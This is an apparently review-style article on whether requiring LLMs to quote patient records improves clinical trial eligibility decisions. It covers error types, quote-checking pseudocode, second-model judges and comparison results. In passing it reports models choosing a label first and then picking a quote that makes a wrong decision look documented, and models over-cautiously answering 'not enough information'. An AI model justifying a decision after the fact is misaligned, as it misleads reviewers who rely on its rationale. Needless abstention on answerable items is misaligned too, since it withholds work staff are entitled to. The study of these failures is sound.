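# Cited rationales from language models in clinical eligibility decisions: do they reduce hallucination and help clinicians catch errors?

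## Eligibility decisions, hallucinated judgements and what a citation can show

A clinical trial admits only patients who meet its eligibility criteria, which the investigators write in advance. Inclusion criteria are requirements a patient must meet, such as a confirmed diagnosis or an age between 18 and 80, while exclusion criteria rule a patient out, such as a recent heart attack. Somebody has to check each patient's medical record against these criteria, and in the past few years researchers have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to do this.

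LLMs sometimes assert facts about a patient that the record does not contain. An eligibility decision based on such a fact, or on one that the record contradicts, is a hallucinated judgement. A common safeguard is to require a cited rationale, in which the model gives a reason for each decision and points to or quotes the passage of the record it is based on. The protection this gives depends on what a reader can learn from the passage and on which mistakes come with a passage to check.

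### Prescreening by hand

Trials usually check patients twice. In prescreening, staff compare medical records with a limited set of key criteria, without contacting patients. Patients who look suitable then hear about the trial and, if they sign a consent form, go through formal screening, with a physical examination, blood tests and scans. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, describes this sequence for early-stage cancer trials and reports that about a quarter of the patients who reach formal screening turn out not to qualify. Those failed screenings cost money. Wrongly excluding an eligible patient at prescreening is harder to detect, because the patient may never hear of the trial. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, report that nearly 40% of trial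 sites recruit too few patients. Refusals don't seem to be the main reason, since Kern reports that 55% to 80% of eligible patients agree when invited.

Research nurses and study coordinators do much of this work, and physicians help with the doubtful cases. The five hospital staff interviewed for *Applied Practice and Possible Leverage Points for Information Technology Support* reported 10 to 28 inclusion criteria per study, and the same range of exclusion criteria. Screening time varies widely. In a children's cancer study described in *Recruitment principles and strategies for supportive care research in pediatric oncology*, nurses screened about 25 patients in 56 minutes a day. *Piloting an automated clinical trial eligibility surveillance and provider alert system* reports much longer times, from about 10 minutes to more than two hours for one patient and one trial. Coordinators in the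 emergency department studied in *A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility* spent 38.5% of their time searching electronic records for candidates.

Most of the difficulty in deciding eligibility comes from free text. A database query can find an age or a coded diagnosis, but symptoms, reasons for stopping a drug and the course of a disease are usually recorded in written notes. The *Piloting* paper cites an experiment on breast cancer trials in which 96% of the information on eligibility criteria appeared only in narrative text. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that the median record was 4,285 words long and that roughly half of all the text duplicated other parts of the record word for word. Clinicians paste old notes into new ones to save time. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in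 clinical notes across specialties and settings* explains that physical examination findings or symptoms may have changed since the earlier visit, so the pasted text can carry outdated findings into the new note. A reader who relies on the new note's date will think those findings are current.

People make many mistakes under these conditions. *Translating evidence into practice* (Syed, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) compared a trial screener's manual decisions with an expert reference for 55 patients in San Antonio. The screener found four of the eleven eligible patients (36.4%), though with so few patients the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 15% to 65%). Manual review took about 20 minutes per patient. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, physicians screened 124 breast cancer cases and varied widely in how many of the suitable patients they found.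 Still, 18 of the 19 were each found by at least one physician, so the available information was sufficient in nearly every suitable case. An LLM can improve on this without being perfect, but its mistakes have to be of a kind that staff can catch.

### The model's task

Studies usually evaluate models on patient-criterion pairs, each consisting of one patient and one criterion. A program gives the model the patient's notes and the trial's criteria, and asks it for an answer on each criterion. In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask for a written explanation, the numbers of the relevant sentences in the note, and a label. Later studies have adapted their system, TrialGPT.

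The labels for an inclusion criterion are "included", "not included", "not enough information" and "not applicable", which covers cases such as a pregnancy test for a male patient. For an exclusion criterion, the first two become "excluded" and "not excluded". The separate wording addresses an ambiguity in how exclusions are written. "Pregnancy" and "The patient should not be pregnant" both serve to exclude pregnant patients, but a pregnant patient satisfies the first phrase and violates the second. "Included" and "excluded" both mean that the criterion is met, and an exclusion criterion counts as met if the patient has the condition that rules them out.

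"Not enough information" is a form of abstention. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM methods for trial recruitment, gives a formal rule for combining yes-or-no answers about whether a patient's data satisfy each criterion. The patient is ineligible if the answer is yes for any exclusion criterion, irrelevant to the trial if it is no for any inclusion criterion, and eligible otherwise. The rule matches how experts make the final selection, but it doesn't account for facts missing from the record. If a system treats missing information as "no", a missing blood test fails an inclusion criterion and drops a patient who may well qualify, while an unmentioned heart condition passes an exclusion criterion and lets in a patient who may be at risk.

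A third answer avoids both outcomes by having a person find the missing information. The system in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) can mark a criterion "Need More Information", as its sample output does for one where the patient data lack imaging details. Kern's system classifies patients, rather than individual criteria, as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous, and emails the investigator about the ambiguous ones. Kern cites earlier studies in which staff could not classify 20% to 25% of prescreened patients from the available data.

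Models sometimes confuse the labels. *Smart Trial* (2025), which tested LLMs on eligibility criteria for patients found through social media, lists confusion between "No" and "Unknown" as one of three representative kinds of error, and found all three across different models and criteria. Jin and colleagues also saw cases where the model was too cautious, answering "not enough information" when a clinician could infer the answer from the note.

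### How a judgement goes wrong

The most obvious error is an invented fact, such as a drug that the patient never took or a test result that appears nowhere in the record. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) used an LLM to extract events from mental health records and found seven hallucinations in an evaluation of 52 notes. Most were medications or laboratory values with some detail that the source did not fully support. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) had models write out their reasoning step by step and found that hallucination and omission were the main failures. Another LLM did the grading. A clinical expert confirmed about 97% of the hallucinations it flagged in a sample, so its flags were mostly right, but this does not measure how many hallucinations it missed. Part of the difference between the studies may be that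 extraction keeps a model close to the text, whereas reasoning gives it more room to add something. Neither study measured eligibility decisions, so neither gives a hallucination rate that can be applied to prescreening.

An outdated value, such as a normal blood count from January, is harder to spot because it really is in the record. Errors of date and threshold are similar. Many criteria require arithmetic (no chemotherapy in the past 28 days, a platelet count above some limit), and a model can find the right sentence but count the days wrongly or misread the unit. Timing was the main weakness in *CliniCIRCA*. It is also much more prominent than negation in the error analysis of *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026), which pairs an LLM with a logic program. One failure in that analysis came partly from confusing the symptomatic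 and asymptomatic thresholds in a criterion on stenosis, the narrowing of a vessel.

A model that misreads negation can take "no evidence of metastasis" to mean that the patient has metastasis. Ghosh and colleagues class this error, along with wrong measurements and wrong time scopes, as a failure to isolate the information in the text. In the literature they reviewed, LLMs recognised medical terms well but still struggled with negation. Those findings cover models from 2024 or earlier. Negation plays only a small part in the 2026 error analysis, which suggests it may matter less now, but one analysis is weak evidence.

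The last error is to assume missing information without saying so. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents the trial-matching system VERDICT, describes LLMs as prone to fill gaps silently and with unwarranted confidence. A case in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* shows how this happens. The trial had criteria on hernias and on ASA class (an anaesthetist's grade of general fitness), but the patient description lacked the information needed to assess them. The program left both values unspecified, the logic solver found values under which the patient would qualify, and the system predicted "eligible" where the reference answer was "ineligible".

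VERDICT handles this by giving every fact one of three statuses. An observed fact comes with the passage that establishes it. An imputed fact has no passage, so the system records the policy that supplied its default value. An unresolved fact has neither. Only observed facts carry a citation, and this limits citations as a safeguard. Exclusion criteria often have to be judged from what the record doesn't mention, since few doctors write down that a patient has never had an organ transplant. When a model answers "not excluded" on such a criterion, it has no sentence to quote for a reviewer to check.

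### Four questions about a cited rationale

When a rationale cites a passage, a reviewer can ask four questions. Is the quote valid, meaning that it appears word for word in the source? Does the passage, read on its own, support the claim? Is the citation complete, meaning that no other passage in the record would overturn the claim? Is the rationale faithful, meaning that the stated reason produced the decision and changing it would change the decision?

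The literature uses "faithfulness" loosely. Jin and colleagues call explanations faithful because clinicians judged them correct. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses the term for agreement with the visible evidence, which is closer to validity and support. In the narrower sense, an explanation is faithful if the reason it gives actually led to the decision, so an accurate reason can still be unfaithful.

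An invented patient shows how the four can differ. A trial requires a serum creatinine below 1.5 mg/dL within the 14 days before the check. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high value suggests they are working poorly. The limit is realistic, since Kern's seven test criteria include creatinine of at most 1.5 mg/dL. When a coordinator checks the patient's record on 20 March, it contains three relevant entries.

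| Date of entry | Text | Days before the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Laboratory report: "Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL" | 46 |
| 12 March | Clinic note, with the February result pasted in: "Labs reviewed, creatinine 1.1 mg/dL" | 8 |
| 14 March | Laboratory report: "Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL" | 6 |

The correct label is "not met". Suppose first that the model answers "met" and quotes a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL from 15 March, but no such entry exists. A text search reveals this error immediately and requires no medical knowledge.

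If the model answers "met" and quotes the February report, the search will find the quoted words. The quotation is valid, but it doesn't support the answer, because a result that is 46 days old cannot show what the creatinine was in the past 14 days. The problem is obvious even to a busy reviewer if the screen shows the date next to the quotation. If it shows only "Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL", the reviewer may miss the problem, because the quotation looks like exactly what the criterion requires.

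The clinic note of 12 March is more likely to mislead a reviewer. The quotation is accurate, the value is below the limit, and the date of the note falls inside the window, so the passage on its own supports "met". The laboratory report from two days later overturns that decision, but a reviewer can't tell from the quotation that the report exists. To be sure that a passage is complete, a reviewer has to search the rest of the record, which is the work the model was supposed to save. For creatinine the search is quick, because laboratory results usually sit in a table that a program can sort by date. There is no such shortcut for a criterion about symptoms or past treatment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, can also have the most effect here.

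Finally, suppose the model answers "not met" and quotes the report of 14 March. The quote is valid, it supports the label, no other entry overturns it, and the decision is right. But suppose the notes also mention chronic kidney disease, and the model would reject any patient with that diagnosis whatever the blood test showed. To test for this, we can change the creatinine in the record from 1.9 to 1.2, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. The correct answer is now "met". If the model still returns "not met", the value it cited did not drive its decision. The original output could not have revealed this fault, which would lead the model to wrongly reject a later patient who has kidney disease but an acceptable creatinine.

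The questions are ordered by the effort they take, and a rationale that passes the last can fail an earlier one. For example, a model that relied on the February value and cited it has accurately reported the basis for a bad decision. That citation is still useful because a coordinator who sees the date can correct the label in seconds. This is probably the best argument for asking for citations.

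If the March entries in the example were missing and only the February report were on file, the right label would be "not enough information", and the coordinator should arrange a new test. A model could quote the February result to show that it is too old, but no quotation can prove that the record holds nothing newer.

### Eligibility outside trials

Doctors and insurers make the same kind of decision elsewhere, when a patient must meet written conditions to get a drug, an operation or an insurer's agreement to pay. In the United States, the insurer's decision often involves prior authorization, a review of the request before treatment. The lists of criteria can be just as long. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated healthcare workflows, the insurer's review tasks involve 9.2 clinical criteria on average and as many as 50.

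The evidence on cited rationales is thinner in these settings. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three models draft letters requesting approval. The clinical arguments were strong, but the letters often lacked billing codes and requests for a specific duration. These letters argue for approval, which is different from giving a checked judgement. The system in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) is closer to that. It retrieves the relevant parts of an insurer's policy, turns them into explicit facts and rules, and produces rationales that a human reviewer can audit. The paper highlights a 44% cut in inference cost and a 4.5% improvement in F1, a score that combines missed and false positives. Neither figure measures whether the rationales helped a reviewer catch an error.

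For treatment decisions, the closest evaluation is *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. Its rubric scores whether a model's answer used the necessary evidence and whether that evidence was sufficient for the decision, and it deducts marks for fabricated or misquoted patient facts. These checks correspond to validity, support and missing information. However, the rubric grades free-text answers about a patient's care and does not test a separate citation for each criterion.

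Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from trial screening, and it is limited. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, found patient-trial matching and eligibility assessment to be the best-supported uses of AI in running trials, but rated their maturity only moderate because most evaluations were retrospective or simulated. Applying the results to treatment or insurance decisions also involves guesswork. A patient loses the chance to join a trial if prescreening returns a wrong "not met", whereas the same error in an insurer's review can delay or deny ordinary care.

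## How systems produce and check cited rationales

Before LLMs, software for matching patients to trials mostly followed fixed rules. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) describes systems that turned eligibility criteria into database queries, and others that copied key details from patient records into structured fields. Staff could trace such a match back to a database field. An LLM works from free text and doesn't show the source of a match by default, so developers ask it for a cited rationale.

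### From record to decision

A system with the full set of safeguards splits the record into numbered passages, retrieves the ones relevant to a criterion, and asks the model for a reason, a citation and a label. It then checks the citation and accepts the answer, retries or refers the case to a person. Real systems often leave out some of these steps.

Splitting records into smaller passages allows more precise citations, but it can separate a test result from its date, or a disease from the heading "Family history" above it. In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching*, Beattie, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) used passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with a 10% overlap so that text at a boundary kept some context. Each passage should also carry the date and type of the note it came from.

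For retrieval, Beattie and colleagues converted the passages and each criterion's prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. They gave the model the five passages closest to the prompt. The model sometimes failed to recognise that a patient met a criterion because none of the five passages contained the relevant fact. Other systems avoid this by supplying more text. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Wornow and colleagues whose prompts ranged from a single criterion with a few snippets to a whole trial with the entire patient record.

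A retrieval failure is hard to correct later because a checker that reads the same passages doesn't have the missing one either. In the earlier creatinine example, if retrieval returns the clinic note with the pasted value but misses the newer laboratory report, the model can give a valid quote that seems to support the wrong answer. Pasted text makes this more likely, since five copies of an old sentence can fill all five places in the retrieved results.

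Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, improved retrieval by having an LLM choose sections of clinical guidelines from short summaries. The LLM's selection included the section a question came from 91.9% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the five sections closest by vector similarity. Some of the remaining 8% may not be failures, because another section could also have answered the question.

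The prompt should ask for the reason, the citation and the label in that order. An LLM generates each token based on the ones before it, so the reason must come before the label if it is to influence the label rather than only justify it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Hamer and colleagues in which the model first explained whether the patient met each criterion and then chose labels based on those explanations.

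There is little evidence on how much the order of rationale and label matters. Beattie and colleagues compared prompts for a structured answer with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for written-out reasoning. With GPT-4 and expert-written guidance, accuracy was 86.9% for structured answers and 85.6% for chain of thought, a difference of about seven decisions out of 520. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought found only 61% of the cases that met a criterion, compared with 80% for structured answers. These results don't isolate the effect of order, but they don't suggest that more reasoning before the label reliably helps. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tried several prompt orders for one of its comparison systems, but its main results cover only the best-performing variant.

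If the citation fails its check, the program can prompt the model again with a description of the error. The retry should let the model change its label as well as its quote, because otherwise it may keep a wrong label and look for a passage that passes. A changed label or a second failed citation is a good reason to refer the case to a person. However, Kern notes that sending cases with missing or uncertain data to manual review delays the eligibility decision.

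### Sentence numbers, passages and quotes

Systems use three main forms of citation, which differ in how much of the checking a program can do.

| Form of citation | What a program can verify | What a reader must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence number | The sentence exists, and the program can display it | Judge whether it is the right sentence and supports the reason |
| Retrieved passage | The model received this passage | Find the relevant sentence, then judge support |
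| Verbatim quote with passage number | The quoted words appear in that passage | Judge support, and read the words around the quote |

Jin and colleagues' TrialGPT cites sentences by number. The numbers are short, and the reader sees the original sentence, so the model cannot misquote it. But a wrong number usually points to a real sentence too, and a program can't distinguish it from a right one. A quote is easier to test, because a model that invents a fact must either invent a quote, which a text search will catch, or attach a real quote that doesn't fit. A reference to a whole passage gives the reader the most work, since a passage of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 words long.

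Zhang and colleagues accept a quote if it matches the cited section exactly, if it matches after minor differences in formatting are removed, or if it leaves out words in the middle and marks the gap with an ellipsis. Adapted to a patient record, the test looks like this:

```
check_quote(quote, passage):
    if quote is empty:
        return INVALID
    if quote appears in passage:
        return EXACT
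    if normalise(quote) appears in normalise(passage):
        return NORMALISED
    if quote contains an ellipsis:
        parts = text between the ellipses, ignoring parts under 10 characters
        if there are 2 or more parts, and all appear in passage in order:
            return ELIDED
    return INVALID

normalise(text):
    use lower case
    standardise quotation marks, dashes and spaces
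    remove bullets and table markup
```

The program should search for the quote only in the cited passage. Pasted text may appear under several dates, so a search of the whole record could match the quote to the wrong date.

A valid quote can still reverse the meaning of the record. If a note reads "Patient reports no chest pain on exertion", the quote "chest pain on exertion" is an exact match, and "Patient reports ... chest pain on exertion" passes the ellipsis rule. To prevent this, a system can reject ellipses and always show the reader the full sentence with the quoted words highlighted.

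### How often medical citations support their claims

The idea of backing answers with checked quotes is older than its use in trial screening. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, which wrote an answer and its supporting quotes as a single piece of text. A special syntax marked the start of a quote, after which the model could produce only exact text from the retrieved documents, so the quotes needed no separate validity test.

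*Verifiable by Design* (2024) reports that models trained to quote more from their training data also became more truthful. That benefit may not carry over to patient records. The paper attributes part of the improvement in the models' answers to the quality of Wikipedia, which human editors carefully curate, whereas a patient record can contain outdated and contradictory entries.

In medicine, research has concentrated on citations of published literature. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presented SourceCheckup, which tests whether the web pages a model cites support its statements. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of this work, at least half of the responses SourceCheckup audited were not fully supported. *MedCite* (2025) proposed a method for generating better citations but concluded that people still need to validate them.

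In the most detailed recent measurement, Zhang and colleagues gave 14 LLMs 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes and relevant sections from four clinical guidelines. The models had to attach a verbatim quote to every clinical claim. A program checked each quote against the source, and another LLM judged whether the valid quotes supported every part of the claim. The table shows results for six of the models.

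| Model | Claims with a valid quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Claims supported by their quotes or other text the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

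Most of the 14 models could copy text accurately, but even the best fully supported fewer than four in five of its claims. The quotes were rarely irrelevant. Of the 645 Claude Opus 5 claims with a valid quote, 244 had full support, 399 had partial support and two had none. Where support was incomplete, the claim usually contained a detail that the quote lacked. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote included the drug, dose and purpose, but not when to start.

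Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more to support. That explains only part of the gap, since the rates were still 59% and 81% among claims under 25 words. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models that quotes must support every point, support improved for most models, though a gap remained.

These percentages don't transfer directly to trial screening. A statement about one criterion is often shorter than a piece of clinical advice, so it may be easier to support in full. But every question in this test had an answer in the guidelines, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to a best case. Patient records often lack the needed fact. The typical failure, a missing detail, would also matter in screening, where that detail could be the date of a blood test.

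### Checking by a second model

A text search cannot check whether a quote supports a claim, so some systems use a second LLM to do this. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the second LLM receives the question, the claim and its quotes, and classifies the claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. It classifies each claim three times, and the system uses the majority verdict.

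On this narrow task, LLMs agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 cases without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.85 with each other and 0.86 and 0.81 with the judge. In the SourceCheckup study, the checking model matched the doctors' consensus on 88.0% of 284 statement-source pairs, while individual doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time.

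High average agreement doesn't guarantee that the checker will catch the first model's mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, and that a checker normally misses 10% of bad citations. If the two models' errors are independent, about five wrong decisions get through. But suppose both models misread an ambiguous abbreviation in the same way, and that this accounts for half of the 50 errors. The checker then passes all 25 of those, plus two or three of the others. In general, the share of decisions that are wrong and go undetected is

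P(model wrong) × P(checker accepts the answer, given that the model is wrong).

The second term can be much higher than the checker's usual error rate because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Using the same model twice makes this more likely. A persuasive rationale may also sway the checker, so it is safer to have the checker read the passage and choose a label before it sees the first model's answer.

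Little direct evidence shows how large this problem is. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash both as the judge and as one of the 14 models under test. They found no sign that it favoured its own answers, but could not rule out an effect from its other roles in the evaluation. When they repeated the judging with GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3, agreement with the original judge was 0.79 and 0.65 respectively. At least one judge must be wrong wherever two disagree, so the judges don't make all the same mistakes. Only human review can find the cases where they agree on a wrong answer.

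Neither a judge model nor a human reviewer can test completeness from the quote alone. To find a later result that overturns the quote, a checker needs the rest of the record and an instruction to look for evidence against the answer. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by having an LLM search a model's entire input for missing support. A checker could search for contradictions the same way, but it would have to reread the record for each criterion. Some systems instead pass extracted facts to a logic solver for the final decision, though an LLM still has to extract the facts correctly.

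### Reasons for and against expecting an improvement

Requiring a citation should reduce hallucinated judgements. If the model copies "Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL" before it chooses a label, the actual value is part of the text that determines the label, so the model should be less likely to use a typical value instead. The requirement may also encourage the model to answer "not enough information" when it finds nothing to quote. Even if neither effect occurs, a reviewer can check a quoted sentence much faster than a whole record.

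The main reason to doubt cited rationales is that a model can settle on an answer first and then find a quote to support it. Asking for the label last doesn't prevent this, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word and may already lean towards "eligible" when it selects evidence. In a long record it will usually find a supporting quote, such as an old normal result that it can cite despite a newer abnormal one, and the citation then makes a bad decision look well documented.

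Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. Their prompt had models write each claim and then attach a quote. For Claude Opus 5, text that the model had received but not quoted could complete the support for another 316 claims, raising the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. The model may have used all the text it received to write its claims, then picked a quote that covered only part of each. Or it may have identified the text that supported each claim but quoted too little of it, which would explain why stricter instructions helped.

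Requiring a quote can also lead a model to make one up. Beattie and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes cited evidence that was absent from the record or came from the prompt's instructions. GPT-4 did this far less often. Checking that each quote appears word for word in the patient's notes catches both errors, so they are the easiest of these problems to control.

Stricter evidence requirements may also add to the excessive caution that Jin and colleagues saw, since a model that needs an explicit quote may not infer a diagnosis from a patient's medication. That reduces unsupported decisions but sends more cases to staff. Only an experiment that runs the same model with and without the quotation requirement can measure the net effect.

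### When the record is silent

If a trial requires "no history of seizures" and a note reads "denies seizures", the model can quote the note, but it has nothing to quote if the record never mentions seizures. The patient may never have had one, nobody may have asked, or the relevant notes may be at another hospital, so the system needs a rule for handling criteria that the record doesn't mention.

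One option is to treat an exclusion criterion as unknown when the patient's notes don't mention it. This is cautious, but if the notes leave out even a few exclusion criteria, almost every patient will need manual review. Treating unmentioned criteria as not met avoids the extra work but risks admitting patients with undocumented conditions.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SatIR*, assume that doctors will document anything important enough that its omission would be surprising. For each condition in a trial that a patient's record doesn't mention, an LLM judges whether the omission should count as evidence for the condition, as evidence against it or as inconclusive. They apply the same assumption to vague diagnoses. A patient whose record says only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because a doctor might leave out "acute". The patient doesn't match a trial for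 ruptured suppurative appendicitis, because a doctor would almost certainly have recorded the rupture.

This is closer to how a clinician reads a record. However, an LLM judges what is salient, and no passage supports that judgement. SatIR at least stores each judgement so that experts can review the assumption. The assumption is weaker when a patient receives care in several places, since a seizure that one hospital documented may be missing from another's notes. The harm is limited because SatIR narrows down a large set of trials before a more resource-intensive method makes the final match.

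When a decision depends on a condition being absent from the notes, a system could describe its search instead of quoting a note, for example "No mention of seizures, epilepsy or convulsions in 42 notes from 2019 to 2026". A program can verify that those words don't appear. The reader must still judge whether the search was wide enough, since a clinician might have written "fits" or listed an epilepsy drug without a diagnosis. Such a description may be enough at prescreening if somebody asks the patient about seizures before enrolment.

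### TrialMatchAI

*TrialMatchAI* (Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system built from open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so patient data need not leave the hospital. A journal version followed in March 2026. In Oslo University Hospital's *Publication in Nature Communications* (2026), Nakken says the system still needs validation in larger and more diverse groups of patients before routine use.

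The system looks for trials that suit a given patient. It removes trials that are closed or clearly wrong for the patient's age or sex, then searches the rest by keyword and by meaning to list up to 500. A small LLM ranks these by how relevant their criteria are to the patient. A larger LLM, Phi-4, then judges each criterion, after further training by Abdallah and colleagues on examples of medical reasoning. It labels inclusion criteria "Met", "Not Met", "Unclear" or "Irrelevant", and exclusion criteria "Violated", "Not Violated", "Unclear" or "Irrelevant".

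The system here uses retrieval only to find trials. The patient's full profile goes into the prompt, so the model can't miss a fact about the patient because a search failed to return it. This works well for short profiles, and the synthetic patients' descriptions in the main tests averaged 156 and 110 words. A full hospital record would be harder to handle this way.

The prompt instructs the model to use only direct evidence from the patient's profile and not to "infer, assume, or extrapolate". But it requires neither a sentence number nor a verbatim quote, so a program has nothing to check. The preprint describes justifications that refer to the supporting information, but the output format has no separate field for these references. The format also puts the label before the justification. Phi-4's extra training makes it reason before it answers, but the justification that a clinician reads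 still comes after the label.

On missing data, TrialMatchAI treats silence as unknown. "Not Violated" requires the patient's data to confirm that the exclusion doesn't apply, and missing data should lead to "Unclear". The system then leaves "Unclear" and "Irrelevant" criteria out of a trial's score. For inclusion criteria the score is

S_inc = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N,

where N counts only the remaining criteria and each weight w is positive for "Met" and negative for "Not Met". The score for exclusion criteria works the same way, and the final score is the average of the two.

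This can favour trials with many unclear criteria. Suppose the weights are +1 for a criterion that is met and −1 for one that is not. A trial with three criteria met and seven unclear scores 3/3 = 1 for inclusion. Another with nine met and one not met scores (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If their exclusion scores are equal, the first trial ranks higher. That may be acceptable in a list of trials to investigate, but a clinician should see the number of unclear criteria next to the score.

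Abdallah and colleagues had experts review 950 patient-criterion pairs from the synthetic patients. Accuracy was 88.8% for "Met", 91.1% for "Not Met" and 89.7% for "Violated", and higher for the other labels. The explanation didn't match the patient's information in nine pairs (just under 1%), so wrong labels were more common than invented explanations. Requiring a quote and testing it for an exact match with the source might have caught many of the nine. It would have missed errors in which the model described the patient correctly but misapplied the criterion, because catching those requires someone to compare the cited fact with the criterion.

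## Comparisons with and without a required quotation

*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on the same texts with and without a required quotation. The task was simpler than prescreening and involved no patients. Most other comparisons test the effect of asking for a reason rather than a quotation, or change several things at once.

### The "Show Your Work" experiment

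Windisch and colleagues used 200 randomised cancer trials published in six major journals between 2005 and 2023. The models read each trial's title and abstract and had to say whether the trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body), both, or neither. A fifth label, "unclear", let the model abstain. Two annotators had settled the correct labels with the help of the full articles, so every trial had a definite answer even if its abstract didn't contain it.

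In one condition the model returned only a label. In the other it also returned a supporting quote from the abstract, and a program checked that the quote appeared there word for word. Each condition ran as a separate request, three times per trial, for a total of 600 runs per model in each condition. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, all on default settings.

The required output had a label line and a quote line, which suggests that the label came first. If so, this is a weak form of the requirement, because the label could be affected only by the instruction to quote and not by the quote itself.

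### Lost answers and changed labels

The table gives the main results. Coverage is the share of runs with a usable label. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the four classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. It is calculated only from runs in which the model gave an answer. For the last column, Windisch and colleagues took the majority label of the three runs for each trial.

| Model | Condition | Coverage | "Unclear" | Invalid output | Macro-F1 | Majority-vote accuracy |
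|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Label only | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.910 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 | Label and quote | 84.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 0.916 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Label only | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.933 | 0.930 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Label and quote | 92.8% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 0.945 | 0.910 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Label only | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 0.828 | 0.785 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Label and quote | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.777 | 0.725 |

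All three models abstained slightly more often when they had to quote. Out of 600 runs, abstentions rose by 11 for GPT-5.2, 12 for Gemini and 10 for Claude. Gemini lost another 21 runs to invalid output, which explains most of its fall in coverage. Those losses are not a sign of caution, and a retry might recover many of them.

The accuracy column seems to count abstentions as errors, since there is no other obvious explanation for GPT-5.2 having an accuracy of 0.785 but a macro-F1 of 0.910. Windisch and colleagues compared the two conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the trials where one condition was right and the other wrong. GPT-5.2 fell from 157 correct trials to 155 (p=0.724) and Gemini from 186 to 182 (p=0.453), differences that could easily be due to chance. Claude fell from 157 to 145 (p=0.009).

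Extra abstentions explain little of Claude's decline. It answered nine fewer runs, the equivalent of three trials, but got twelve fewer trials right. Most of the loss must therefore come from wrong labels, which fits the fall in macro-F1 among the runs it answered.

A possible cause is the rule that a quote must be one continuous piece of text. Most of the remaining errors across the models involved trials that admitted both groups of patients but that the model labelled as metastatic only. Showing that a trial admits both groups may take two separate sentences, and a model that can quote only one may give the label that sentence supports. Windisch and colleagues suggest that the strict rule may have hurt some models more than others, but they didn't test a looser one. If this explanation is right, a screening system should accept several quotes per criterion, since many criteria combine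 two or more conditions.

### Valid quotes and supportive quotes

GPT-5.2 gave a valid quote in 83.3% of its runs, and Gemini and Claude each did so in 91.2%. Most of the remaining runs had no quote, usually because the model had abstained. Quotes rarely failed the exact-match test, with 6 failures for GPT-5.2, 16 for Gemini and 20 for Claude.

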